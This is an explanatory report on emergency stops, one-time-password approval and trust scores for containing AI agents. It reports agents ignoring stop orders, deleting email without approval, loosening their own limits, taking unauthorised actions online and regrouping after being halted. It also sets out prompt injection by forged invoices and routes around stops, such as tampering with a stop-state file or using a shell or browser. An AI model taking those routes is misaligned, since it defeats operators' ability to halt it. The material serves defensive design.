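# Emergency stops, one-time-password approval and trust scores for containing misbehaving AI agents

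## What the three controls do and where they act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can also run commands on a computer, send email or pay a bill, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. Three controls can limit the damage when an agent misbehaves partway through a task. An emergency stop halts the agent, or part of what it can do, until someone deliberately lifts the stop. One-time-password (OTP) approval lets the software block a sensitive action until a person approves it with a short code, valid once or briefly, which shows that the sender has a particular secret or device. A trust score is a number, updated from the agent's recorded behaviour, that sets the limits on what the agent may do.

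Businesses have been trusting agents with increasingly sensitive work, as TechTarget notes in a guide to "kill switches" for agents. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. After that, interest in ways to halt an agent mid-task spread beyond specialists.

### The agent loop

For example, a company's accounts department might use an "invoice agent" that reads suppliers' invoices and can send email and make payments. The company is the agent's operator, the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

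The language model inside the invoice agent cannot pay anyone. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation. The request is a tool call, and the other software is the runtime, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the "harness". A tool call contains very little data. The sample in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has an identifier, the name of a weather tool and two inputs, a city and a temperature unit. A payment call would look much the same, with an account number and an amount as inputs.

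A short run of the invoice agent goes like this:

1. The runtime sends the model the operator's instructions, the task ("pay the invoices due this week") and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call to read the first invoice.
3. The runtime opens the file, adds its text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
4. The model replies with another tool call, this time to pay €1,840 to the account number on the invoice.
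5. The runtime makes the payment and sends back the bank's confirmation.
6. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, usually because it has finished.

Some of the text in that conversation comes from strangers. A forged invoice can include an instruction to use a different account number, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Between steps 4 and 5 the payment exists only as a request, so software can still hold it, refuse it or let it through. The place where this happens is the enforcement point, and the operator does not always control it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and one request from the operator's software can trigger several calls to them before any response comes back. A check in the operator's runtime usually comes too late to stop those calls, so the operator's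 main decision is whether to enable the tool.

### A rule in the prompt and a check in the runtime

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks tool calls against rules that its users write. A rule can deny a call, require a person's confirmation or allow it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. Anthropic states that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

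The operator of the invoice agent could write "never pay a new supplier without asking" in the prompt. But this rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as the invoices. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that untrusted text in the invoices can therefore override the rule, however carefully the operator words it. A check in the runtime compares the account number in the tool call with a list of known suppliers, and gives the same result whether or not the model followed its instructions.

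How much these controls matter depends partly on how often models disobey, and current models often obey. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 went through 840 runs of office tasks with one tool forbidden, and neither ever used it. Zero uses in a group of 84 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%, which is high for an agent that makes payments all day. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports similar obedience to explicit rules about the order of steps in banking, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing anything. However, the agents in that experiment broke some conduct rule in 8.8% of episodes, and in 9.7% when the customer was impatient and a note mentioned satisfaction targets, though the difference may be due to chance.

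Prompt rules seem to fail most when the request and the rule use different words. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) gave an agent a tool for editing its own settings. Six of those settings limited the agent, for instance by controlling who could message it and where it could write files. They then sent the agent requests whose shortest solution was to loosen a limit. Half of the requests named the setting, while the rest only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi.

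With no defence, a version of GPT-5.6 saved a forbidden change on 25 of 72 requests. A prompt that listed the six settings by name stopped every request that used those names, but 10 of the 36 requests that described a goal still ended in a forbidden change, compared with 8 of 36 with no prompt rule. A prompt that described the forbidden effects had the opposite result. When Hossain and Mahmud put the check inside the settings tool, neither that model nor a much smaller one saved a forbidden change in 167 cases, although they tried to in 65 of them. Without those attempts, the result would not show whether the check had done anything. The test was small, with six wordings of each kind of request.

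Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a larger gap with a small open model acting as an airline's customer-service agent. With the airline's policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the calls that changed a record broke the policy. With a gate in front of the tools, built automatically from the same policy, 2.6% did. The model's weakness probably inflates the first figure, and the researchers work for the company that developed the gate. Such violations are also easy to miss. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, point out that a booking tool often accepts any well-formed request, including a forbidden cancellation. In their tests of a budget model, 78% of the failures left a wrong record and no error message.

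One experiment by Yu and colleagues resembles the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to pay a bill from a file in which an attacker has planted an account number. The gate permits payments only to parties whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history, and it blocked every payment to the attacker's account. It also blocked the legitimate payment, because the real supplier's account number appeared only in the bill. Much of an invoice agent's work is paying account numbers it finds in documents, so refusing all such payments would make it nearly useless. This is the practical reason for an approval gate, which holds a tool call until a person approves it.

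### Covering every route

A check outside the model still fails if the agent can get around it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes its principle of complete mediation from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the authorisation that governs it. A component that enforces this rule is called a reference monitor. According to *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), a reference monitor must also resist tampering and be small or orderly enough for someone to evaluate.

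Complete mediation is difficult with agents because some of their tools are very general. The check that Hossain and Mahmud tested covers only the settings tool, and an agent with a shell (a program that runs typed commands) can rewrite the settings file directly. A Claude Code rule against the command `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the host computer, points out that a check at the tool layer covers only the actions an agent declares. If the invoice agent has a browser logged in to the bank's website, it can still make payments there when the payment tool is blocked.

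### Failing closed

Enforcement software sometimes crashes or loses its network connection. A control fails closed if it then refuses actions, and fails open if it lets them through. Reddy and colleagues built their gates to fail open so that a faulty gate would not block legitimate work. When a gate crashes, the runtime logs the error and executes the call anyway. That is reasonable in a benchmark but a poor choice for payments, since an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent, as *Kairos* notes.

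The wording of a rule can determine whether a gate allows or blocks a call when information is missing, even if nobody chose that outcome. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks a call until some condition holds. If the supplier records are missing, a gate with the rule "do not pay suppliers on the fraud list" finds no entry and lets the payment through, while a gate with the rule "pay only suppliers on the approved list" blocks it.

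A system may also fail open through a path its designers have forgotten. *ZeroGate* (2026) warns of fallbacks buried in ordinary retry logic and recommends trying the protected operation with the agent's own credentials, then switching the gate off and verifying that no other process can carry out the operation. If the system fails closed, the agent stops working whenever the check is down, which delays some tasks, such as sending invoices.

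### One payment under each control

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay €48,000 to an account the company has never paid before. If the payment tool requires an OTP, the runtime holds the call. A finance manager checks the payee and amount against the invoice and enters a code, and the runtime makes the payment. The next large payment needs a new code.

An emergency stop applies to all of the agent's activity. If a clerk notices three strange payments in a row and triggers the stop, the runtime executes no further tool calls, even harmless ones, unless the operator has chosen a narrower stop. A payment already in progress (an in-flight action) may still go through. TechTarget advises operators to keep the stop outside the model's reasoning because an agent that can ignore a stop command will do so. The article offers no evidence for this sweeping claim, but the advice is sound because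 a stop that needs the model's cooperation has the same weakness as a rule in a prompt.

The trust score does not affect the €48,000 payment, only what the agent can do afterwards. The monitoring rules may count the payment as an anomaly, an event that counts against the agent whether or not it did harm, and lower the score, which makes the rules for later calls stricter. An agent that could pay up to €500 without approval in the morning may need approval for every payment by the afternoon. If the supplier was genuine, the anomaly was a false alarm and the agent has been restricted unnecessarily. The money is already gone if the supplier was a fraud, because the score changes only after an event has been recorded. An OTP can stop the first bad payment if the manager actually checks the payment before approving it.

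ZeroClaw's *The security model* describes a runtime with two of these controls. The operator can list actions, such as shell commands and file writes, that each need a one-time code. A separate command halts all in-flight tool calls, and the operator can require a code to resume. Both features are off by default. When ZeroClaw blocks a single call, the model receives an error message and can retry, apologise or ask the user. The agent is still running and may try another route, which is a good reason to have the stop command as well as the code requirement.

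### The emergency stop in machinery

The emergency stop comes from heavy machinery. ISO (2006), the international standards body, defined it as a function that a single human action initiates to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. An ordinary shutdown follows a set order of steps so that the machine isn't damaged. An emergency stop gives up that order to stop the machine faster, even if that damages it. A panicking person has to be able to work it, so the devices are simple. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists palm buttons, ropes, bars and foot pedals without covers.

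The 2015 edition of the ISO standard, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, requires a stop to override other functions and stay in force until someone resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine, so resuming work is a separate decision. For the invoice agent, this would mean that lifting a stop does not release the payments that piled up during it. An earlier edition, also in iTeh Standards' catalogue, distinguishes an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. Software designers face much the same choice between aborting in-flight actions at once and bringing them to an orderly end.

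Factory stop buttons fail closed because current flows through the switch in normal operation, so a broken wire halts the machine. Engineers still treat the button as a supplement to guards and barriers, which protect people automatically, because the button helps only if somebody recognises the danger and reaches it in time. A stop button for an AI agent has the same limit, since the agent can send many emails while a clerk is still reading the first alert.

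A dead man's switch can stop a machine without anyone noticing a problem, because the machine runs only while a person keeps signalling. A train driver holds down a handle or a pedal, and letting go applies the brakes. Walk-behind lawn mowers sold in the United States since 1982 must stop their blades within three seconds of the user releasing the controls. The switch fails if the signal continues after the person stops paying attention. In 2003 a train driver at Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Many modern trains therefore also sound a regular warning and brake unless the driver responds.

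TechTarget recommends a software version of this device, in which an agent switches to a locked or limited mode if it loses its connection to the system that can stop it. But a signal that a server sends automatically has the same flaw as the Waterfall pedal, because it can continue for hours with nobody watching.

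## How an emergency stop halts an agent

An operator can halt the invoice agent at six places. A clerk can type "stop" into the chat. An administrator can kill the agent's process, close the gateway that its tool calls pass through, cancel its credentials, block its network traffic or cut its link to the servers that run the model. Each method breaks the agent loop at a different point and leaves other parts of the loop working.

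### A message in the chat

Typing "stop" is the easiest way to halt an agent and the least dependable. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a Mac mini to sort her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that it carried on despite repeated orders to stop, which she sent from her phone. Yue ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but such a promise doesn't change the runtime.

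The press reports all rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. She says the agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which the runtime shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) repeats her view that the instruction to seek approval was lost during compaction. This would explain why the agent didn't ask first, but not why the stop messages failed, since she sent those while the deletions were already under way.

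There are at least two possible reasons. The model may not have received the messages in time, because a runtime can pass a new message to the model only between steps, and some runtimes hold messages back until the current task ends. If one tool call starts a script that deletes thousands of emails, the model won't receive the word "stop" until the script has finished. Or the model may have received the messages and carried on anyway because it treated them as more text in the conversation. Yue's account doesn't establish which happened. A runtime can avoid both problems by intercepting the word "stop" before it reaches the model and halting the agent directly.

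### Killing the process

Yue finally stopped the agent by killing its runtime on the host machine. Once the runtime is dead, nothing receives the model's tool calls, so the stop doesn't depend on the model obeying. But this requires access to the right machine, which Yue didn't have from her phone. A company with agents on dozens of servers may need several minutes just to find the process. Killing it also stops any other agents that share the runtime. MuleSoft, a software company that sells a more selective stop, claims that most platforms don't offer one.

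A terminated process can also be restarted. The open-source runtime ZeroClaw can run as a background service under systemd, which starts and supervises services on many Linux computers. An administrator can set systemd to relaunch any service that exits. This setting helps with recovery from crashes, but it can also undo an emergency stop. Programs that the agent started earlier may also keep running after it stops.

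The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on this problem on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency was responding to several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. It wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately at any time. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC warned that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and recommended controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model's servers. The NCSC based the advice on its own research and experiments and plans to replace it with formal guidance.

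The same advice is also relevant to Yue's case. The NCSC pointed out that an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when its context is compressed, so operators may need to repeat critical instructions. It also told operators not to rely on prompting alone.

### Closing the tool gateway

Some companies route tool calls through a gateway, a server between their agents and the systems the agents use. An administrator can block one agent at the gateway without finding the machine it runs on. The agent's process keeps running with its conversation intact, which helps anyone investigating what went wrong.

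The model also keeps running and proposing calls. Each call fails, but the operator still pays for the model's output. The agent may try a route that bypasses the gateway, such as its own shell or a browser already logged in to the bank.

### Cancelling credentials

The service an agent connects to enforces credential revocation. If the bank cancels the invoice agent's key, it refuses any payment request that uses it, whether the request comes from the payment tool, a script or a second copy of the agent. The agent can still change or delete files on its own computer, and some access tokens stay valid for a while after the operator cancels the account behind them.

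Revoking an agent's access is much simpler if the agent has its own credentials. If it uses a clerk's login, cancelling that login also locks out the clerk, and the bank's records can't show which of them made a payment. The NCSC recommends a separate identity for every agent. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that this lets the operator tell which agent did something odd at 2 a.m. and switch off only that one.

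The NCSC also suggests not giving the agent credentials. Instead, a proxy, a server that relays the agent's requests, adds the credentials to each one. To stop the agent, the operator tells the proxy to stop adding them. This takes effect on the next request, so the operator doesn't have to wait for a bank and twenty suppliers to cancel credentials.

### Blocking the network

A network block stops payments, emails and uploads at once, including those made through tools the operator has forgotten about. It doesn't stop local damage, so the invoice agent could keep deleting accounting records from its own disk. A careless block can also cut off the administrator, who may be using the same connection to read the logs and reach the process. A separate management connection avoids this.

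The effect of the block depends on what the agent could reach beforehand. Heaton summarises an NCSC scale with four levels of network restriction. At level 1, the agent can reach the whole internet. At level 2, it can reach only approved destinations, and at level 3, only the service that runs the model. At level 4, it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the agent's sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can access.

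For an invoice agent at level 2, an administrator can empty the list of approved destinations without changing anything else. At level 3, blocking the network is the same as cutting the link to the model. At level 4, there is no outside connection to cut, so the operator has to stop the runtime or the local model.

### Cutting the link to the model

If the runtime can't reach the model, it gets no new tool calls, so the agent can't start anything further with any of its tools. This includes tools that the provider runs on its own servers, which the operator's gateway never handles. It also works when nobody is sure which tools the agent has.

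After an emergency stop cuts an agent off from its model, the agent's last tool call may still be running. If the model has just started a script that pays 200 invoices one after another, the script can finish without the model. Some runtimes also switch to a second model when the first stops responding. This protects against outages, but it also defeats the stop, so the operator has to cut the agent off from every model it can use.

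The NCSC's combination of stopping the process, restricting the network and cutting the model link makes sense because these measures fail in different cases. A network block contains a process that the administrator hasn't found yet, and killing a process stops file deletions that a network block would allow.

### ZeroClaw's four levels

ZeroClaw added its emergency stop in February 2026 in a published code change, *feat(security): add otp and estop phase-1 foundation*. The stop has four levels, which an operator sets by typing a command on the computer where ZeroClaw runs. The last column of this table applies them to the invoice agent.

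| Level | What the operator names | What it is meant to block | What the invoice agent might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill-all | Nothing | All of the agent's activity | Nothing |
| Network-kill | Nothing | Network access | Alter or delete local files |
| Domain-block | Website addresses, such as `*.chase.com` | Access to matching sites | Pay through a different bank |
| Tool-freeze | Tools, such as `shell` or `browser` | The named tools | Reach the same system with another tool |

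Running `zeroclaw estop` with no arguments triggers kill-all. This suits an emergency because a frightened person can trigger the broadest stop with the shortest command. The narrower levels take more thought but let useful work continue. For example, if the invoice agent sends odd payments to one bank, an operator can block that bank's website while the agent keeps filing invoices.

Several levels can be on at once, and each can be lifted separately. For example, an operator might freeze the shell, block a bank and then cut the network, and later lift only the network cut. By default, lifting any level requires a one-time code.

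The emergency stop is off by default, so the stop command in the February code does not run until the operator enables the feature in ZeroClaw's settings. Someone who first tries the command while an agent is deleting files gets an error message that shows which setting to change.

### The saved state

When the operator triggers a stop, ZeroClaw records it in a small file, by default `estop-state.json` in a folder in the user's home directory. It reads this file at startup. Without this record, any restart would lift the stop, including an automatic relaunch by systemd within seconds.

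The source code of gloamy, another agent runtime with the same four levels and settings, shows how such a file works. The file holds yes-or-no values for kill-all and network-kill, a list of blocked sites, a list of frozen tools and the time of the last change. To update it, the program writes a complete new copy under a temporary name and then renames that copy over the old file, so a crash during writing leaves the old version intact.

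If the file exists but the program can't read it, both runtimes fail closed by activating kill-all. In gloamy's code, the fallback also overwrites the file with one in which kill-all is the only active stop. If the operator had blocked a bank's website before the file was damaged, lifting the kill-all leaves the site unblocked until the operator remembers to block it again.

If gloamy finds no file at startup, however, it assumes that no stop is active. A new installation has no file and could hardly start otherwise, but this also lets someone lift every stop without a code by deleting the file and restarting the program. Gloamy also accepts a file that someone has edited to turn the stops off, as long as the format is valid. The fallback protects against accidental damage but does little against tampering.

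An agent may be able to reach the stop file and tamper with it. Gloamy lets only the user account that owns the file read or change it, but an agent often runs under that same account. By default, ZeroClaw confines the agent's file and shell tools to a working folder, which should keep them away from the stop file. Its least restrictive setting, "Full", lifts that confinement, so only a list of forbidden paths and the operating system's sandbox still protect the file. An operator who uses that setting should put the file where the agent's account can't write to it.

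### Whether a running agent notices

ZeroClaw's stop command is a short-lived program, separate from the agent. It loads the file that stores the stop state, changes it and exits. The stop affects an agent that is already running only if the agent rereads the file before its next tool call or is notified in some other way.

ZeroClaw states that the command halts all in-flight tool calls. Its configuration reference for the February code mentions reading the file at startup but no check before each call. The gloamy code reads the file only when it loads the stop manager, the component that tracks stops. After that, the manager checks for stops using its own copy in memory. An agent that loaded the manager in the morning and kept it all day would miss a stop triggered at noon. The rest of the runtime could solve this by reloading the manager before every call. The gloamy code comes with five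 tests, which cover combinations of levels, restarts, a corrupt file and the code needed to resume. They all test the stop manager on its own, and none starts an agent and tries to stop it.

So the documented behaviour is plausible, but this evidence doesn't confirm it. An operator can settle the question in a few minutes by giving a test agent a long series of harmless tasks, triggering kill-all from another window and counting the calls that still go through. A second test should trigger the stop during one slow call, because a stop that refuses the next call may not interrupt the current one.

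Until those tests pass, it is safest to trigger the stop before killing the process. If systemd relaunches the agent, the new process should read the file and detect that the stop is already in force. Killing the process first could let a new copy start work before the stop is triggered.

### Check-ins on a walking robot

A related problem is that a stop command is useless if the link that carries it has failed. Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, addresses this by applying the dead man's switch to a network connection. Its *E-Stop Service* describes a robot whose motors have power only while one or more outside computers keep checking in, so the robot stops if the check-ins stop.

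An operator first sends the robot a list of the computers to expect and the maximum time each may go between check-ins. Each computer registers and then checks in. The robot allows power only if every listed computer has registered, has checked in without requesting a stop, and has stayed within its time limit. Sending a new list cancels the existing registrations, and the robot then behaves as if someone had ordered an immediate stop.

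At each check-in, the robot also sends a number, which the computer must send back with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer doesn't reset the clock, so a faulty program that keeps sending the same message can't keep the robot powered. A correct answer shows that the software is working but, like the pedal at Waterfall, can't show that anyone is paying attention.

A computer can request either of two kinds of stop. `CUT` removes power from the motors immediately, which could make a standing robot fall. `SETTLE_THEN_CUT` has the robot try to halt and sit down before it loses power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies an immediate power cut as stop category 0 and a controlled stop followed by a power cut as category 1. In category 2, the machine comes to a controlled stop but keeps its power, which the standard does not accept as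 an emergency stop.

Killing an agent's process resembles a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop would let the current tool call finish, record the result and then shut the process down. This is better if the agent is halfway through writing an accounting file, but worse if it is sending a payment to a fraudster. Closing the gateway while the agent's process keeps running is closest to category 2, because the agent is idle but could act again as soon as a route opens.

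ZeroClaw's levels set how much of the agent to stop, while the robot's `CUT` and `SETTLE_THEN_CUT` set how abruptly to stop everything. A runtime could offer both choices, for example by freezing the payment tool immediately but letting a file update finish.

When an agent depends on check-ins, a brief network fault can halt useful work. Boston Dynamics required the service through version 3.2 of its software, but customers can operate a robot without it from version 3.3 onward.

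### How many calls get through

No stop is instantaneous. The number of tool calls that an agent can complete after someone triggers a stop has a simple upper limit:

calls after the trigger ≤ *r* × *d* + *f*

Here *r* is the agent's highest call rate, *d* is the propagation delay (the time from the trigger until the enforcement point starts refusing calls), and *f* is the number of calls in flight at the trigger.

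Suppose the invoice agent sends two payment reminders a second, and its runtime checks a central server for a stop signal every 30 seconds. In the worst case, the operator triggers the stop just after a check, so the agent runs for almost 30 more seconds and sends about 60 more reminders, plus any in flight. If the operator triggers the stop at a random moment, the agent runs for another 15 seconds on average and sends about 30 more reminders.

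An operator can reduce any of the three quantities. If the runtime checks for a stop before every call, *d* falls almost to zero and only the calls in flight remain. If it has to query a distant server, a rate limit helps as much as a faster check. A limit of one call every five seconds, for example, reduces the 60 reminders to 6. The number in flight can exceed one because ZeroClaw by default runs independent tool calls in parallel when none of them needs approval.

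The formula can also be used to find the longest acceptable delay. If an operator can tolerate five more payments from an agent that makes two a second and always has one in flight, the delay can be at most two seconds.

In a system with check-ins, a stop order takes effect quickly if it arrives normally, but if the connection fails, the machine continues until the time limit runs out. One of the computers in the Boston Dynamics scheme can have a limit of up to 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours. An agent making two calls a second would complete about 131,000 calls in that time. A check-in system is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the operator also chooses a short limit.

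Even a correct limit on the number of calls doesn't limit harm, because a single shell command can delete ten thousand files. For an agent with a shell, the size of *f* matters less than what the calls in flight are doing. The limit also fails if the stop message gets lost and the agent treats silence as permission to continue.

The formula covers only the calls an agent makes after somebody triggers the stop. On 28 July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test of AI agents. It had run the task 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's specialist team quickly contained the incident, within roughly an hour of discovering it, but an agent making two calls a second could complete 7,200 calls in an hour. Cutting the propagation delay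 from 30 seconds to 1 would prevent at most 58 of them. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous agents during office hours, when more people are watching, which could prevent far more.

### Two commercial kill switches

Software companies now sell emergency stops for businesses that run many agents. The descriptions below of how MuleSoft's and CrowdStrike's products work come from the vendors or from press reports based on their announcements, not from independent tests.

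MuleSoft describes its Agent Kill Switch as generally available. An administrator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole tenant (everything in one customer account). ZeroClaw's narrower levels remove particular abilities from an agent, whereas MuleSoft's scopes determine which agents or conversations stop. A company with thirteen invoice agents could stop the faulty one and keep the other twelve running.

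MuleSoft's product acts on the agent's links to the model and to other agents. MuleSoft says it blocks a stopped agent at all of the company's model proxies at once, so the agent can't switch to a different one. This addresses the problem of runtimes with a second model, if all the agent's model traffic goes through those proxies. MuleSoft's description doesn't mention killing the agent's process or cancelling its credentials, so a script already running might continue.

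MuleSoft also promises that a single "Restore" returns the agent to its exact state before the stop, and argues that a false alarm then wastes only seconds. If this is true, staff would have less reason to hesitate before stopping an agent. But restoring the agent can't recall an email it has already sent, and a stopped agent may miss a deadline. MuleSoft's advice to practise a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't doing real work is sensible whichever product a company uses.

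According to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*, the security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 for customers of Falcon Guardian, its agent-monitoring product. An authorised administrator can terminate an agent and cut off its access to the corporate network. The administrator can also block the agent from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers, since a killed process could otherwise be relaunched.

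CrowdStrike says in its announcement that the product is available today and describes terminating an agent "at its root, where it runs", but it also says the stop works first at the gateway and "soon" on the endpoint, the computer running the agent. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also lists endpoint termination as the next step. At launch, customers got a gateway stop with a network block and a ban on relaunching, so an agent working on local files could have continued until the endpoint feature arrived.

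In both products, a person has to decide to press the button. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argued in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easy and the hard part is knowing which one to stop in time. AISI's hour supports his point about timing, although Yue knew which agent to stop and still couldn't do it from her phone. Some vendors remove the human delay by letting software stop the agent. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a product from Trust3 AI that can halt an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a set level. This is faster, but a false alarm can halt a healthy agent before anyone has looked at it.

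## What can keep running after a stop

A stop blocks only the tool calls that have not yet passed the enforcement point. Suppose a clerk halts the invoice agent at 10:00 and its runtime refuses every call from then on. The bank may still be processing a payment the agent requested at 9:59. An email service may still send forty reminders the agent scheduled for the afternoon. A second agent, which the invoice agent asked to chase missing invoices, may still be running on another server with its own access token.

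### Requests, queues and retries

Once the runtime has sent a request to another company's service, halting the runtime doesn't recall it. Some protocols let the runtime send a cancellation afterwards, but the receiver may not act on it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the stop controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the receiving agent tries to cancel the task but doesn't guarantee success. Under MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver may ignore the cancellation.

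Work that an agent has scheduled can still run days after the agent is stopped. If the agent has told the bank to pay €1,840 on Friday, the bank will do so even if the agent no longer exists. Likewise, an operating system's scheduler will still run the agent's jobs, and a separate program will still process messages the agent left in a queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) separates two questions: who has lost permission, and whether work accepted under the old permission can still take effect. To answer the second, an operator needs a list of every place where the agent can leave work for later.

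Emptying the queues isn't enough if other agents can refill them. In workflow tests by Zhan and colleagues, one agent produced bad data and others acted on it. When a late alert arrived, 76 of the resulting actions could still be prevented, but only one of them was in a queue. The other 75 would have come from steps that hadn't started.

Retrying after a timeout is risky because the original request may still go through. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that services running language models have returned timeout errors for calls that their servers went on to finish. If a bank does this with a payment and the runtime tries again, the supplier gets paid twice. Retries can also undo a stop, because a program that keeps resending a refused payment will succeed as soon as someone lifts the stop, unless the operator has cleared the backlog first.

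### Child agents

An agent can often hand part of its task to a child agent, which has its own conversation and sometimes its own process and credentials. Killing the parent may leave the child running.

Cancelling the parent's permissions may not stop the child either. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking permissions between agents, requires that a child keep working if another chain of authority still covers it. For example, if the invoice agent and a purchasing agent share a child, the child stays active when the invoice agent loses access. This is sensible in routine administration but dangerous if the child has already read a forged invoice.

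Zhan and colleagues measured what happens when a stop covers too few agents or too many. In 42 runs with bad data on A2A, cancelling only the faulty agent prevented all further harmful actions in 12. In the other 30, harmful actions continued because other agents had already read the data. Cancelling every agent prevented further harmful actions in all 42 runs but lost all the healthy work at risk. Their system, AIRLOCK, records what each agent reads and pauses only the agents that the bad data has reached. It also prevented further harmful actions in all 42 runs, and its default setting kept a median of 83% of the healthy work.

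Those alerts correctly named the faulty output, which a real operator may not be able to do. In a stress test with 63 agents, AIRLOCK prevented further harm in only 1 of 22 runs. The records it relies on typically reached its controller about 30 to 90 seconds late.

A stop can also miss agents that start later. Before they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that within two days after the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents had built another board. About 700 agents later joined the attack. An operator who stops a group of agents therefore also needs to block new launches and close the channel the agents were using.

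### Leaks in agent frameworks

Many developers build a runtime from a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and functions to pause, cancel or time out a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these functions prevent actions in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

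The first tests used small fixed programs with no language model, so a model's choices couldn't affect the result. Each simulated tool wrote to a log at the moment a real action would become irreversible. Before running each test, Khan defined what would count as a violation.

| Leak | How it could affect the invoice agent | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling leak | One branch of a step waits for approval while a parallel branch makes a payment | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
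| Reject after effect | A manager rejects the payment after it has gone out | The same five |
| Replay double execution | The agent makes a payment and then pauses for approval; on resuming, it repeats the step and pays again | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Cancellation orphan | The runtime reports a cancelled run, and the payment goes out afterwards | All six, depending on how the tool runs |
| Timeout zombie | The runtime reports a timeout, and the payment goes out afterwards | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

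The leak most relevant to an emergency stop is the cancellation orphan, a tool that keeps running after its run is cancelled. In all five Python frameworks, cancelling a run did not stop a tool running on a separate thread. Three of them did stop tools written as asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the runtime. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools finished their work after the cancellation. A clerk pressing a stop button cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

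Better designs are possible. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers set a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so they discover the problem before anything runs. Khan also tested Temporal, which records each step of a long job so that the job can survive a crash. Temporal avoided the double payment when the job resumed, but it could cancel a running tool only if the tool kept checking in with it.

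Some actions continue during an approval pause for a different reason. The framework pauses one branch of a step and lets the others finish. In 1,000 LangGraph workflows that Khan generated at random, all 577 actions due to run in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that came after the request on the same path did. A developer can therefore protect a payment by placing it after its own approval, but this doesn't stop other actions running alongside it.

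### The 215 leaks

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the sibling leak. Each model did each task 100 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. In 215 of them, an action that should have waited took effect while the run was paused for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these leaks, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while a DeepSeek model had none.

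A leak followed every time a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless lookup. The paper acknowledges that this was nearly inevitable, because Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the action on another. The 215 leaks therefore mostly measure how often these models, some of them now old, request several actions at once. All of them were failures of an approval pause, so the evidence that cancellation fails comes from the tests without a model.

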